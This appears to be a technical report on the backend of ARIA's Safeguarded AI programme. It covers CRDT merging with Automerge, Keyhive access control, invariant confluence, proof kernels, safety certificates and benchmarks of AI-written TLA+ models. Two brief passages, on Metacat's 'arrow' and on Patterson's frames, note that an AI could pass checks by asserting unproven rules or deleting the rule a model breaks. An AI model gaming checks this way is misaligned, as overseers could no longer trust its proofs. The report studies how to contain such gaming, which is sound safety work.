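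This works because the merge operation, written ⊔, has three properties: A ⊔ B = B ⊔ A, (A ⊔ B) ⊔ C = A ⊔ (B ⊔ C), and A ⊔ A = A. Copies can therefore exchange edits in any order and grouping, and can receive the same edit twice without changing the result.

### CatColab's use of Automerge

CatColab stores its notebooks as Automerge documents, which lets several people edit one model together. Until March 2026 its server synchronised them with automerge-repo, a package for the JavaScript system Node. Topos Institute then replaced it with samod, an equivalent written in Rust, completing a move to a backend written entirely in that language. According to the August update from Automerge (2026), samod uses the same network protocol as the JavaScript version, so the two can still exchange documents. In June CatColab gained a separate Julia service for heavier computation, though only a proof-of-concept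 analysis used it at that point.

The March release also dealt with a bug in CatColab's rich-text editor that could corrupt an Automerge document so badly that nobody could open it again. Ink & Switch fixed the fault in the underlying software, and CatColab's developers improved their detection of corrupted documents. Proof-checking a model does not protect it if the storage layer damages it after the check. Automerge's developers seem to take this risk seriously, as the July update from Automerge (2026) reports a sustained effort to correct faults in how the library synchronises documents and compares versions.

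Since June, CatColab has also kept snapshots of each notebook. Users can undo and redo changes, view the full list of time-stamped edits, and jump to any of them. These snapshots record the history of a single notebook, but Ammann's agents would need many parallel branches, with a record of why each one failed.

### GAIOS and the right to edit

GAIOS, the programme's shared platform, grew out of Patchwork, Ink & Switch's environment for version-controlled documents and small programs. Tools in GAIOS work on Automerge documents, so a team that adds a simulator does not have to build its own storage, history and access control. *Ink & Switch's ARIA Safeguarded AI Programme, new faces*, a newsletter from September 2025, shows CatColab running inside Patchwork.

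Ink & Switch's staff work in Patchwork every day and keep most of the lab's documents and prototypes in it, according to the lab's *A Peek At Patchwork Progress*. They also build the software, so their experience is weak evidence of how a grid operator would fare with it. On its Manifund funding page, the lab describes GAIOS as an operating system on which people and language models work together on safety-critical tasks, and warns that the wider programme will probably miss some of its goals.

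A shared platform for such tasks needs control over who can read and change each model. By default, anyone who learns an Automerge document's ID can edit it. Web services avoid this problem with a server that checks every request. **Local-first** software can't rely on such a server, because each device holds a full copy and must keep working offline. Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* describes the lab's solution, an access-control system whose rules travel with the document.

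Under Keyhive, each document has its own cryptographic key and grants rights to other keys through signed statements. A key can belong to a single device, a group of devices can represent a person, and a group of people can represent an organisation, so an operator can admit a whole department at once. Automerge's guide lists four levels of access, each including those above it in this table. The right-hand column is an illustration.

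| Level | What the holder can do | Possible holder for a grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Pass on encrypted data without reading it | A cloud server |
| Read | Decrypt the model | A regulator |
| Edit | Change the model | An engineer or an AI agent |
| Admin | Administer the model | The grid operator |

The members need a shared encryption key that changes when someone leaves. Keyhive arranges their keys as the leaves of a binary tree with the shared secret at the root. A member who replaces a key normally updates only the path from that leaf to the root, which is about ten steps in a group of 1,024, but in bad cases the work grows to roughly one step per member. The standard version relies on a central server to order simultaneous changes. Keyhive's version, BeeKEM, instead keeps the results of both changes until a later change supersedes them.

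A device needs the whole history of an encrypted CRDT document to display its current state, so the key to recent content also decrypts everything before it. If the operator gives an auditor access today, the auditor could read every past version of the grid model, including the abandoned ones.

Revoking someone's access is harder than granting it. A dismissed engineer keeps whatever is already on their laptop, and could also backdate a new edit to before the dismissal, with no central clock to disprove it. In November 2025 Ink & Switch was still working on how to block backdated edits. By July 2026 Automerge's developers had begun to add a record of who wrote each change, which they expect to make revocation workable. The programme needs the same record to achieve its aim of full provenance, since a history of edits is much less useful to an auditor if it doesn't reliably show who made them.

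GAIOS already runs an initial version of Keyhive. Ink & Switch's *Dispatch* (2026) reports that the software signs every message and checks the sender's rights to the document concerned. Other developers can add Keyhive to their Automerge applications through an alpha package. With this package, a programmer who calls `create` instead of `create2` gets a document with no access control or encryption, and sees no warning. A user who clears the storage that holds their key permanently loses the identity tied to it.

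The lab has also been replacing the synchronisation server, which held every document in memory and sometimes timed out under heavy load. The new system, Subduction, sends documents in chunks and does not need to read them. Its developers have been tuning it for Patchwork users who load a few thousand documents at a time, but a large group of agents might need to load far more.

### Copies that agree on an invalid model

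Keyhive can verify that two people are allowed to edit a model, but not that their edits are consistent with each other. Suppose a power station has a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW), and the model has a rule that its committed power (what it has promised to supply) plus its reserve (what it holds back for emergencies) must not exceed 100 MW. If Ana raises the reserve on one copy and Ben raises the committed power on another, each copy can satisfy the rule but the merged model can break it.

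| Version | Reserve | Committed | Total | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 70 | 90 | Holds |
| Ana's copy | 30 | 70 | 100 | Holds |
| Ben's copy | 20 | 80 | 100 | Holds |
| After merging | 30 | 80 | **110** | Broken |

The edits touch different fields, so Automerge keeps both, and every copy then shows the same impossible plan. A CRDT ensures **convergence**, meaning that the copies agree, but not that the result is valid. Git would produce the same result if the two numbers were in different files. A central database that enforced this rule would accept one edit and reject the other, but only if both people were online.

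Merging can damage a model's structure as well as its numbers. Alex Warth, who is building a live programming system on Automerge at Ink & Switch, gives the example of the list 1, 2, 3, 4, in which each item points to the next. One user swaps 2 and 3 while another swaps 3 and 4. The merged list either stops after 1 and 3 or loops forever, depending on which user's edits Automerge applies last. This happens because Automerge replays the pointers each user wrote, and the second user chose theirs without seeing the first swap. If the software had instead carried out "swap 3 and 4" after the first swap, the list would have stayed intact.

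Warth therefore favours data types that record what the user meant to do. Automerge's built-in lists already do this, and Warth reports that these lists and some careful programming have made failures rarer than the team expected. Automerge's developers accept the criticism and say that no general solution is widely agreed on.

Recording intentions would not help in the power station example, though. "Raise the reserve by 10" and "raise committed power by 10" are both clear, but applying them in either order brings the total to 110, so the software has to take the rule itself into account.

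### Which rules survive merging

In 2014 the database researchers Bailis, Fekete and colleagues introduced **invariant confluence**, a property that determines whether a rule needs this attention. An invariant is a rule that must hold at all times. It is invariant confluent for a set of permitted edits if, whenever those edits lead from the same valid starting point to two valid versions, A and B, the merged version A ⊔ B is also valid.

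This condition is both necessary and sufficient for disconnected copies to accept all valid edits, converge, and still obey the rule. If it fails, no design can achieve all three. While Ana is offline, her laptop cannot find out whether Ben has changed anything, so it must either accept an edit that may clash with his or make her wait.

The answer depends on the permitted edits and the method of merging as well as the rule. For the power station:

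- If people can raise both numbers, the rule fails the test, as the merged total of 110 shows.
- If people can only lower them, it passes, because neither number can end up above its starting value.
- If people can change only the reserve, and the merge picks one person's value, it passes. Each candidate was already valid alongside the fixed 70 MW.
- If the merge instead adds up everyone's changes to the reserve, it fails. Two increases of 10 MW give a reserve of 40 and a total of 110.

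The same test applies to the structure of a model. Adding places and transitions to a Petri net cannot break the rule that every transition joins existing places, but deleting a place can, because someone else may be connecting a transition to it. A backend could let agents add to a model freely and reserve its more demanding safeguards for deletions and shared limits.

### Remedies for the other rules

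**Checking after the merge** keeps editing fast and leaves clashes to be resolved later. Coln, a database that Martin Kleppmann, Vincent Liu, Owen Lynch and others are developing, rejects any merge that would break a declared constraint. Ana and Ben would keep their separate versions until one of them, or an AI, corrected the total.

Software can also settle the clash by itself. Every copy replays all the edits in one agreed order and skips any that would break the rule. If Ana's edit comes first in that order, the station ends up with 30 MW of reserve and 70 committed, and Ben's change disappears. An edit that arrives late but belongs early in the order can therefore undo work that the software had already accepted. Such a rollback is a nuisance in a draft, but it is much worse if Ben has already sold the extra power. *Serializable transactions for peer-to-peer databases* (Gustafson, 2025)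 develops a related approach that needs no central authority but has to tolerate rollbacks.

**Reserving shares**, which database designers call escrow, prevents the clash in advance. The station starts with 10 MW to spare, so Ana and Ben could each receive 5 MW. Ana can then raise the reserve to 25 MW while offline, Ben can raise committed power to 75 MW, and the total cannot exceed 100 MW. However, neither can make the 10 MW increase they wanted without asking for the other's share. Escrow suits any limit on a sum, including a limit on risk. For example, if the whole grid's permitted probability of failure is one in 10,000 per day, each subsystem's team could receive part of that allowance. Escrow cannot enforce a rule such as "the list must not loop".

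**Coordinating some writes** means sending changes to the two sensitive fields through a server that handles them one at a time, while names, notes and layout still merge freely. Ana's increase would succeed, and Ben would learn immediately that 80 is too high, but nobody could change either field while offline.

### Local-first editing with proof-aware writes

The power station example also shows why two of Ammann's aims, local copies and proof-aware writes, can conflict. Ana could attach a correct proof that 30 + 70 is at most 100, and Ben could attach one for 20 + 80. Each proof relies on a number that the other person changed, so neither applies to the merged model.

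The two aims are compatible when each theorem names the exact model version it is about. "Ana's version satisfies the rule" remains true whatever happens to later versions. Agents can prove many such statements on separate copies and pool them freely, because a collection of permanently true statements stays true as it grows. Bailis and colleagues call such a collection invariant confluent.

No design can accept every locally valid edit immediately and also guarantee that the latest shared model always satisfies every rule. A merge has to be treated as a separate write, with its own proof, before its result becomes the shared version. Agents could keep exploring on their branches in the meantime. This arrangement is compatible with Ammann's aims, which allow for failed merges. An operator would then install only a controller whose certificate names the merged version, not one that relies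 on certificates from the branches.

How well this works depends on how long it takes to check merges. If the software stores Ana's proof with its assumption that committed power is at most 70 MW, it needs to recheck the proof only when a change raises committed power above that limit. Thousands of agents working on unrelated parts of a grid would then seldom delay each other. But if their work all depended on the same few limits, failed merges could use up much of the time that local copies save.

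Coln is the programme's most direct attempt to combine these properties. Ink & Switch describes it as a language for defining data, built on a local-first database suited to incremental proof-checking, with planned links to the widely used proof assistant Lean. It resembles geolog, which Lynch also works on. Obsidian Systems (2026) hosts a geolog prototype whose listed features already include automatic checking of axioms and a commit history. Coln reuses Automerge's storage engine and synchronises through Subduction, but in July 2026 Automerge's developers still called it "heavily pre-alpha".

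## Checking proofs and certificates

A database that accepts some changes only with a proof depends on the program that checks the proof. As in the grid example, an untrusted AI can search for proofs, because its mistakes only waste computing time. A false theorem passes the check only if the checker has a fault.

### Small kernels and untrusted proofs

Lean and similar proof assistants use a small core program, the **kernel**, for the final check of each proof. The software around the kernel, including any AI that writes proofs, can be large and unreliable without weakening the guarantee that accepted proofs are valid.

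Axiom Prover, an AI system from Axiom Math, leads Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs, with 264 problems solved. One of its theorems concerns cyclotomic integers, which are sums of roots of unity (complex numbers with some power equal to 1). The "house" of a cyclotomic integer is the largest absolute value among its conjugates, a finite family of related numbers that includes the integer itself. According to the theorem, if a cyclotomic integer is real and its house lies between 2 and 76/33, the house must be one of five values, such as √5. Mathematicians had already proved this on paper, and the AI's task was to produce a proof that Lean accepts. To rely on the result, a person has to read the statement and run the checker, but does not have to follow the argument or know how Axiom Prover found it.

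A file from an untrusted source could still run harmful code while Lean processes it, or change a definition so that the theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, processes the AI's file in a sandbox to contain such code. It can also run a second, separately written kernel called nanoda, so that a false proof would have to exploit faults in both kernels. According to its documentation, people who download a ready-built copy of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, are trusting that nobody has altered the definitions in it.

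A kernel can be very simple. Wilson (2026), in *Metacat*, describes a checker whose only basic operation is substitution, which replaces the placeholders in a rule with actual formulas. Take the rule "from A and *A implies B*, conclude B":

1. The proof supplies two formulas, "the pump is on" and "if the pump is on, the tank fills".
2. The checker matches them against A and *A implies B*. Both occurrences of A stand for "the pump is on", so the match succeeds.
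3. The checker builds the conclusion, "the tank fills", and passes it to the next rule in the proof.

If the second formula were "if the valve is open, the tank fills", A would have to stand for two different things, so the checker would reject the proof.

Metacat, like the older system Metamath, has almost no built-in logic. Users declare the rules they want, which keeps the kernel small but means that some of the trust moves to their files. In the language of *metacat*, the code that Wilson publishes under the name statusfailed, the keyword `arrow` declares a rule without proof, while `def-arrow` declares one with a proof attached. An AI could get any theorem accepted by adding an `arrow` that asserts it, so an auditor has to read every `arrow` but can leave checking the proofs to the machine. Lean builds much more logic into its kernel, so users have to trust a larger kernel but declare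 less themselves.

### The formats in ARIA's call

Engineers write safety arguments in more than one language. In its 2025 call, ARIA named six existing kinds of proof for the backend to support.

| Format | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB and Alethe | No values satisfy a given set of conditions | No permitted disturbance takes the grid from inside its band to outside it |
| eRHL, a logic for comparing two probabilistic programs | The average results of the two programs differ by at most a stated amount | A new controller adds at most one in 10,000 to the chance of failure |
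| Neural barrier certificates | A system never gets from its starting states to a forbidden one | A drone under neural control never enters closed airspace |
| Certificates of positivity | A polynomial is never negative | *x*² − 2*x* + 2 = (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is at least 1 |
| Branch-and-bound certificates | No solution to an optimisation problem beats a stated bound | No schedule of power stations costs less than £9,000 an hour |
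| Lean 4 | Any theorem that someone can state and prove in Lean | The theorem about cyclotomic integers |

SMT-LIB is a language for writing problems for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. To prove that a system is safe, an engineer asks the solver to find a violation. If the solver finds one, the values that produce the violation are the counterexample that ARIA wanted the backend to return. If none exists, the solver can write a proof in the Alethe format for a smaller program to check.

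Branch-and-bound certificates divide the work between solver and checker in a similar way. Suppose a planner needs 150 megawatts (MW) from two power stations, which can each supply up to 100 MW and cost £5,000 and £4,000 an hour to keep on. A solver splits the problem into cases. If either station is off, the other would have to supply all 150 MW, which is above its limit, so those cases are impossible. The only remaining case has both stations on, at £9,000 an hour. A real problem may need millions of cases, and choosing good splits is the hard part. Zucker's *proof objects* describes such a certificate as a tree of dual vectors. The tree records the splits, and each dual vector lists the weights for one case. For each case, the checker multiplies the constraints by their weights and adds them up, which gives either a bound on the cost or a contradiction such as 100 ≥ 150.

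Ammann wants specifications to compare using the AI with doing nothing. The eRHL format suits this comparison because one program can represent the grid with the AI's controller and the other the grid without it.

Each separate checker needed to support these formats adds to the trusted base. The backend could keep that base smaller by translating the other proofs into Lean, so that one kernel checks everything, but a translated proof may be much longer and slower to check. If a Lean theorem relies on an Alethe proof about a grid, someone also has to establish that the grid's variables and limits mean the same in both.

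### A certificate worked by hand

A simple example is a system whose state is a single number *x*. At each step *x* becomes 0.5*x* + *w*, where *w* is a disturbance between −0.4 and 0.4. The state starts within 0.5 of zero and must always stay within 1 of zero.

A certificate for this system is a set of states that contains every starting state, lies inside the safety limit, and cannot be left under any permitted disturbance. The system therefore starts in the set and never leaves it, so it never breaks the limit. The table shows the results for four candidate sets. For a set of values within *c* of zero, the largest possible next value is 0.5*c* + 0.4.

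| Candidate set | Contains the start? | Inside the limit? | Largest next value | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.65, outside the set | No |
| Within 0.8 | Yes | Yes | 0.8, inside the set | Yes |
| Within 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.9, inside the set | Yes |
| Within 1.2 | Yes | No | 1.0, inside the set | No |

The set within 0.8 is the smallest that works. The system can approach 0.8, moving from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.725 and then 0.7625, but never passes it. The checker only has to confirm three inequalities to accept the set.

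If the real disturbance can reach 0.6, the state can go from 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.0, and then to 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.1, which breaks the limit. The state can also break the limit from 0.5, since two such disturbances in a row take it to 0.85 and then 1.025. The system would then be unsafe, although the proof would still be valid because it only covers disturbances of at most 0.4.

A certificate can also fail while the system remains safe. If disturbances reach 0.5, the state can leave the set within 0.8 but not the set within 1, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. The system becomes unsafe only when disturbances can exceed 0.5, so a monitor that raises the alarm at the first disturbance above 0.4 would sometimes do so unnecessarily. If disturbances reached 0.6, the monitor would have one step to hand over to a backup controller while the state was still at or below 1.0.

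### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

With many variables it is often easier to describe the set by a function. A **barrier function** *B* assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every forbidden state.
- Whenever *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, the next state also has *B* ≤ 0, for every permitted disturbance.

In the example, *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 0.8 works. The set within 0.8 is exactly where this function is zero or negative.

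A **Lyapunov function** *V* measures how far a system is from its desired state, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. It is zero at that state and positive elsewhere. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) gives the basic principle that if *V* never increases as the system runs, a system that starts with *V* below a fixed level stays below that level. One function therefore supplies a family of nested safe sets. The paper treats these sets as more fundamental than the values of *V*.

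For the example, take *V* = |*x*|. Without disturbances *V* halves at each step, so the state returns to zero. If the largest disturbance is *d*, the next *V* is at most 0.5*V* + *d*, and repeating this for *t* steps gives

|*x* after *t* steps| ≤ 0.5ᵗ × |*x* at the start| + 2*d*.

The influence of the starting state fades, while that of the disturbance stays below 2*d*. Control theorists call this property **input-to-state stability**. This result is more informative than the certificate for 0.4 because it holds for any value of *d*. The long-run bound is 0.8 when *d* = 0.4 and 1.2 when *d* = 0.6, so an engineer who isn't sure about the 0.4 can calculate how much an error in it would change the bound.

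When disturbances are random, a function called a **supermartingale** can play a similar role. It is never negative, and its average value at the next step is never higher than its current value, so the probability that it ever reaches a level *L* is at most its starting value divided by *L*. If it starts at 1 and is at least 10,000 in every forbidden state, the system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever entering a forbidden state. Finding the function is again the hard part. An ARIA-funded theory project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham extends these certificates to specifications in temporal logic, which can require, for instance, that a system always return to normal after a fault.

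### Neural certificates

A good set is easy to guess when the state is one number. A grid model with a neural controller may have thousands of variables, and nobody could write a suitable *B* or *V* for it by hand. Ammann expects AI to train a neural network to compute the function instead, even where writing it out would be hopeless. A typical procedure goes back and forth between a learner and a verifier:

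1. The learner samples some states and adjusts the network until the conditions hold at all of them.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network becomes a certificate.

Ammann wants the backend to store certificates alongside the models they are about and feed counterexamples into the next round of search.

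More sampling cannot replace the verifier. If the conditions fail only in a gap 0.001 wide, somewhere in a range 2 wide, a thousand random samples would miss the gap about 60% of the time. The odds get much worse with more variables. If the state has ten variables and the faulty region covers a tenth of the range of each, it occupies one ten-billionth of the space, and a million samples would almost certainly miss it. An evenly spaced grid doesn't solve the problem, because a spacing of 0.01 takes about 200 points for one variable but about 10²³ for ten. Even a grid that size would not prove that the conditions hold between its points without a limit on how fast the function can change.

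Verifiers instead check whole regions at once, so one short calculation can cover infinitely many states. In the worked example, if *x* is between −0.8 and 0.8, then 0.5*x* is between −0.4 and 0.4. Adding a disturbance between −0.4 and 0.4 gives a result between −0.8 and 0.8.

The bounds from such calculations can be too loose to prove the required property. Suppose a controller computes *x* − *x*, which is always zero. A verifier that tracks only ranges gets an answer between −1.6 and 1.6, because it does not record that both terms are the same number. Cutting the region in half gives tighter bounds in each part, so the verifier keeps splitting until every part passes or it finds a counterexample. This is again branch and bound, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

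The network's own structure adds more cases. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, *z*), which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. The function |*x*| − 0.8 is a small network of this kind, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Its two units require only two cases, *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0, and the function is a straight line in each. But a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Good verifiers rule out most combinations quickly, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

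This complicates Ammann's argument that certificates are far easier to check than to find. The argument clearly holds for the set within 0.8, but a neural barrier function may be fairly quick to train and very slow to verify. The verifier can also be a large program with its own bugs. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its splits and bounds, so that a small checker can replay them without repeating the search. The complete certificate is then the neural network plus a proof that it satisfies the three conditions, and the proof may be far larger than the network.

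Rounding is another difficulty, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In the worked example, the largest next value for the set within 0.8 is exactly 0.8. This leaves no margin, so a tiny rounding error could take the state out of the set. The set within 0.9 is safer in practice because its largest next value is 0.85. A verifier has to include rounding in its bounds, or at least leave a margin larger than the possible error.

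### Certificates for systems made of parts

Verifying a whole grid at once may be out of reach even when each part is manageable. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out how to combine certificates for the parts, with funding from the programme. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If *φ* is the set of safe states, *α* the assumption and *γ* the guarantee, the certificate has to establish two implications:

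- If the current state satisfies *φ* and the input satisfies *α*, then the next state satisfies *φ*.
- If a state satisfies *φ*, then the output satisfies *γ*.

Suppose the state *x* from the worked example feeds a second device, whose own state *y* moves to 0.5*y* + 0.5*x*.

| Component | Assumption | Largest next value | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First device | *w* within 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8 | *x* within 0.8 |
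| Second device | *x* within 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | *y* within 0.8 |

To certify the pair, the checker only has to confirm that the first device's guarantee implies the second's assumption. If an engineer replaces the first device with another that also keeps *x* within 0.8, the second device's certificate still applies. If *w* can reach 0.6, the best general guarantee is that *x* stays within 1.2, and the check fails at the connection between the devices, so the engineer knows where to look.

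When components feed each other, each certificate relies on the other component's guarantee. The argument is sound despite this circular dependence because, in this framework, a component's output depends only on its current state and not on its current input. The guarantees at one step therefore justify the assumptions needed for the next.

For systems that change continuously, Capucci and Myers replace yes-or-no properties with Lyapunov functions. Suppose two regions of a grid have energy-like measures *V*₁ and *V*₂. Each would die away on its own, but each region also disturbs the other, and an outside disturbance *D* acts on the second:

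- d*V*₁/dt ≤ −*V*₁ + 0.3*V*₂
- d*V*₂/dt ≤ −*V*₂ + 0.3*V*₁ + *D*

Adding the two inequalities gives d(*V*₁ + *V*₂)/dt ≤ −0.7(*V*₁ + *V*₂) + *D*. The connections reduce the decay rate from 1 to 0.7, so the combined system is still stable. Capucci and Myers call this reduction the **slack**. It adds up as more connections join the system, and the combined certificate is valid only if enough decay remains.

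The sum sometimes fails to prove that a stable system is stable. If the first region's sensitivity to the second rises from 0.3 to 1.2, the total contains the term +0.2*V*₂ and the proof fails. Giving *V*₂ a weight of 2 fixes it: d(*V*₁ + 2*V*₂)/dt ≤ −0.4(*V*₁ + 2*V*₂) + 2*D*. An AI could search for suitable weights for hundreds of regions, and checking the weights it proposes takes only arithmetic.

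A further rule extends a safety certificate from a simple model to a more detailed one if every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one. For example, an engineer could prove a frequency limit for a model with one variable and apply it to a model with a thousand generators. The correspondence must hold exactly, and establishing it could take most of the effort.

*Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) lists the minimum ingredients that Lyapunov's method needs in a general category, and proves that a system in such a setting is stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function in the paper's generalised sense. Every stable system in such a setting therefore has a certificate to search for, but the theorem need not help to find it, and a small neural network may not be able to represent it.

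Capucci and Myers's work is theoretical, and they leave practical implementations for later. They also plan to extend it to supermartingale certificates and to requirements about whole histories of a system. Their worked example, a chain of two components, swaps the components' assumptions in a key inequality. A type-checker would catch this error because the two assumptions take different kinds of input.

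### What the funded teams have released

Four funded teams work on this part of the backend. University College London is responsible for parallel proof checking for monoidal theories, Adjoint Labs for compiling string diagrams to run on graphics processors (GPUs), Zeroth Research for automated reasoning, and Obsidian Systems for coordination. Little of their work on checking was public by late 2026, and there seem to be no published speed measurements.

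A monoidal theory is a formal system in which steps can run side by side as well as one after another. A string diagram draws such a system as boxes joined by wires, and a proof can be drawn the same way, with a box for each rule and a wire for each formula. If no path of wires connects two boxes, neither depends on the other, and a computer can check both at once. The longest chain of dependent steps limits the speedup. A proof that is one long chain would not speed up, but a proof with a million steps whose longest chain has 1,000 could in principle be checked up to 1,000 times faster.

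This matters mainly for very large proofs. If thousands of agents each produce a small proof, thousands of copies of an ordinary checker are enough. But if one agent produces a proof about an entire grid, extra copies do not help unless the checker can divide the proof among them.

The closest public software to the University College London project is Metacat, which Wilson developed at the company Hellas AI. Wilson does not present Metacat as part of the programme, but it builds on algorithms for processing diagrams in parallel that Wilson developed with Fabio Zanasi, a University College London researcher who led one of the programme's theory projects. Metacat represents proofs as diagrams and checks them by visiting the boxes in order of dependence. It works on small examples from first-order logic, and anyone can install it under the two licences that ARIA requires. Wilson hopes the representation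 will allow automatic parallel checking, but reports no timings. Metacat still lacks definitions, abstraction mechanisms and good support for writing proofs, which a practical theorem prover needs.

The GPU work also has some public precedents. In the 2025 call, ARIA asked for GPU versions of operations from category theory, including double colimits, which glue structures together along their shared parts. GPUs are fast when they apply the same operation to long arrays of numbers, so software first has to store diagrams in a form that allows this. Hellas AI's *open hypergraphs* is an open-source library for this, intended for proofs, programs, circuits and neural networks. *CATGRAD* (Wilson, 2024) describes a compiler that turns string diagrams of neural networks into code for training them, which runs without a deep-learning framework. Adjoint Labs made neither, and does not appear to have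 released a compiler or benchmarks of its own.

A GPU checker is also harder to trust, because code that runs thousands of operations at once is usually longer and harder to inspect than a simple kernel. The backend could use the GPU checker to guide the agents' search and a small, slower checker to decide which proofs to accept. That would protect the stored theorems, though agents might still waste effort on invalid proofs that only the GPU checker accepts.

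Zeroth Research is a new non-profit in Birmingham. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* describes the non-profit's plan for proofs that one machine can learn and another can check efficiently, covering systems that respond to their surroundings and involve chance. The planned software would connect automated reasoning with the tools people use to train neural networks. The stated goal is to overcome the "curse of dimensionality", the explosive growth in the number of cases that made the grid of sample points above unworkable. The page is a request for money to cover cash flow, travel and computing, and it gives no benchmark results for these aims.

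Obsidian Systems' most concrete public contribution is the geolog prototype, which checks axioms automatically. ARIA's programme page gives no figures for how large a proof the programme's tools can check or how long checking takes.

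## Writing formal models with AI assistants

A proof checker needs a world model to check proofs against, and AI agents will write many of these models as well as the proofs. In *Changing the frame*, Evan Patterson of the CatColab team considers how people should share this work with the agents. Topos Institute published the essay in two parts, on 18 September and 23 October 2026.

### An argument for strict rules that are easy to change

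A **frame** consists of the concepts, language and rules that someone uses to write a formal model and that software uses to type-check it. For a scientific model, the frame might be a system of differential equations with parameters. For a program, it is roughly the programming language and its libraries. A spreadsheet has a very loose frame, a grid of cells that accepts almost anything. A strict frame blocks mistakes, but also useful things its designer did not foresee.

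Patterson's argument has six steps:

1. People prefer loose frames. A general-purpose programming language nearly always offers some way to proceed, and most people would rather muddle through than hit a wall.
2. Loose frames leave important rules unwritten. A software team's abstractions, meaning its agreements about what each part does and assumes, depend on a shared understanding that code and documentation only partly record. Good programmers notice when a change departs from these agreements, and may stop to rethink the design.
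3. Language models make formal text cheap but erode the abstractions. An agent takes the path of least resistance and copies surface patterns, without knowing what the team has agreed but never written down.
4. People catch fewer problems when they review than when they create. Writing a model forces them to face its difficulties, while reviewing one is passive and often boring.
5. A type checker should therefore enforce the rules. A file of written instructions to the agent only makes suggestions.
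6. The rules must also be easy to change, or people will go back to loose frames.

Databases show why the last step is difficult. SQL has powerful commands for defining a schema and querying the data, but much weaker ones for changing the schema later, so programmers improvise code that often goes wrong. Edwards, Petricek and colleagues (2024) treat schema change as an open research problem and offer challenge cases for testing solutions. Patterson expects category theory to help because it studies the mappings between schemas as closely as the schemas themselves. Schultz and Wisnesky (2015) show that a mapping from one schema to another determines three standard ways of moving data between them, so a programmer could state the mapping and let software move the data.

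The fourth step is plausible, but Patterson offers no evidence for it. The last two steps are also in tension, because an agent that can change the rules as easily as the model can remove an error by deleting the rule that the model breaks. A frame that is easy to change therefore needs some control over who changes it and on what grounds.

The fifth step has support from outside the programme. InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* recommends embedding specialised languages in ordinary typed programming languages, so that the compiler's error messages can help an AI fix its code.

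### How cheap formal text has become

The first half of the third step is clearly true. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how Armstrong and collaborators translated several results about fluids and diffusion into Lean in two to three weeks. One project produced 414,000 lines of code in about 48 hours. A 145-page research paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines, or roughly 1,860 lines per page. In April, Armstrong did not expect to be formalising his own articles by the end of the year.

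Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read all 270,000 lines. A world model has no such check, and one that an agent writes in two days may be far too long for anyone to review.

The erosion of abstractions is harder to establish. Patterson describes it as how coding agents appear to behave "at present" and cites no measurements. The claim may also soon be out of date. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) identifies three significant jumps in the abilities of coding agents over the year to November. Testing the claim directly would require tracking large projects over months of AI-written changes and measuring whether their designs stayed coherent. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether an AI can work out the unwritten rules of an existing system well enough to model it.

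### Modelling the real system or the textbook

Much of this evidence uses TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once, such as a database spread over several servers. A TLA+ model lists the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. A program called TLC then searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks an invariant.

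The Specula team, researchers at several universities and Microsoft, asked the AI model Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a data store whose servers stay in agreement by following the Raft protocol. The result passed its syntax checks and ran in TLC. But according to the team's article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, Claude had essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about how Etcd itself works.

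The team built a benchmark, SysMoBench, to tell the two apart. It gives an AI the source code of eleven systems and puts each resulting model through four tests:

- **Syntax:** does the model compile?
- **Runtime:** can TLC run it without errors?
- **Conformance:** does it match what the real system does? The benchmark records real runs and cuts them into single steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after. TLC then checks whether the model allows each step.
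- **Invariants:** does it satisfy the properties that the system should have?

Most language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but the latest leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on simple locks and badly on distributed systems. Gemini 3.1 had the best score on invariants, at 81%.

A formal model written by an AI can look right and still misrepresent the system. In ZooKeeper, a service that helps groups of servers coordinate, the servers elect a leader, and each server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The formal model Claude Sonnet wrote added each new vote to a set without removing the old one, as many textbook models do. If a server votes for A and later switches to C, ZooKeeper counts only the vote for C, while the model keeps both. The model can therefore reach election results that ZooKeeper cannot.

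The same model also made servers ignore messages from a later round, which real servers process in every election. A ZooKeeper server that receives such a message first moves its own clock forward and then processes the message, but Claude merged the two steps into a single condition. A proof about this model would therefore cover impossible elections and miss real ones.

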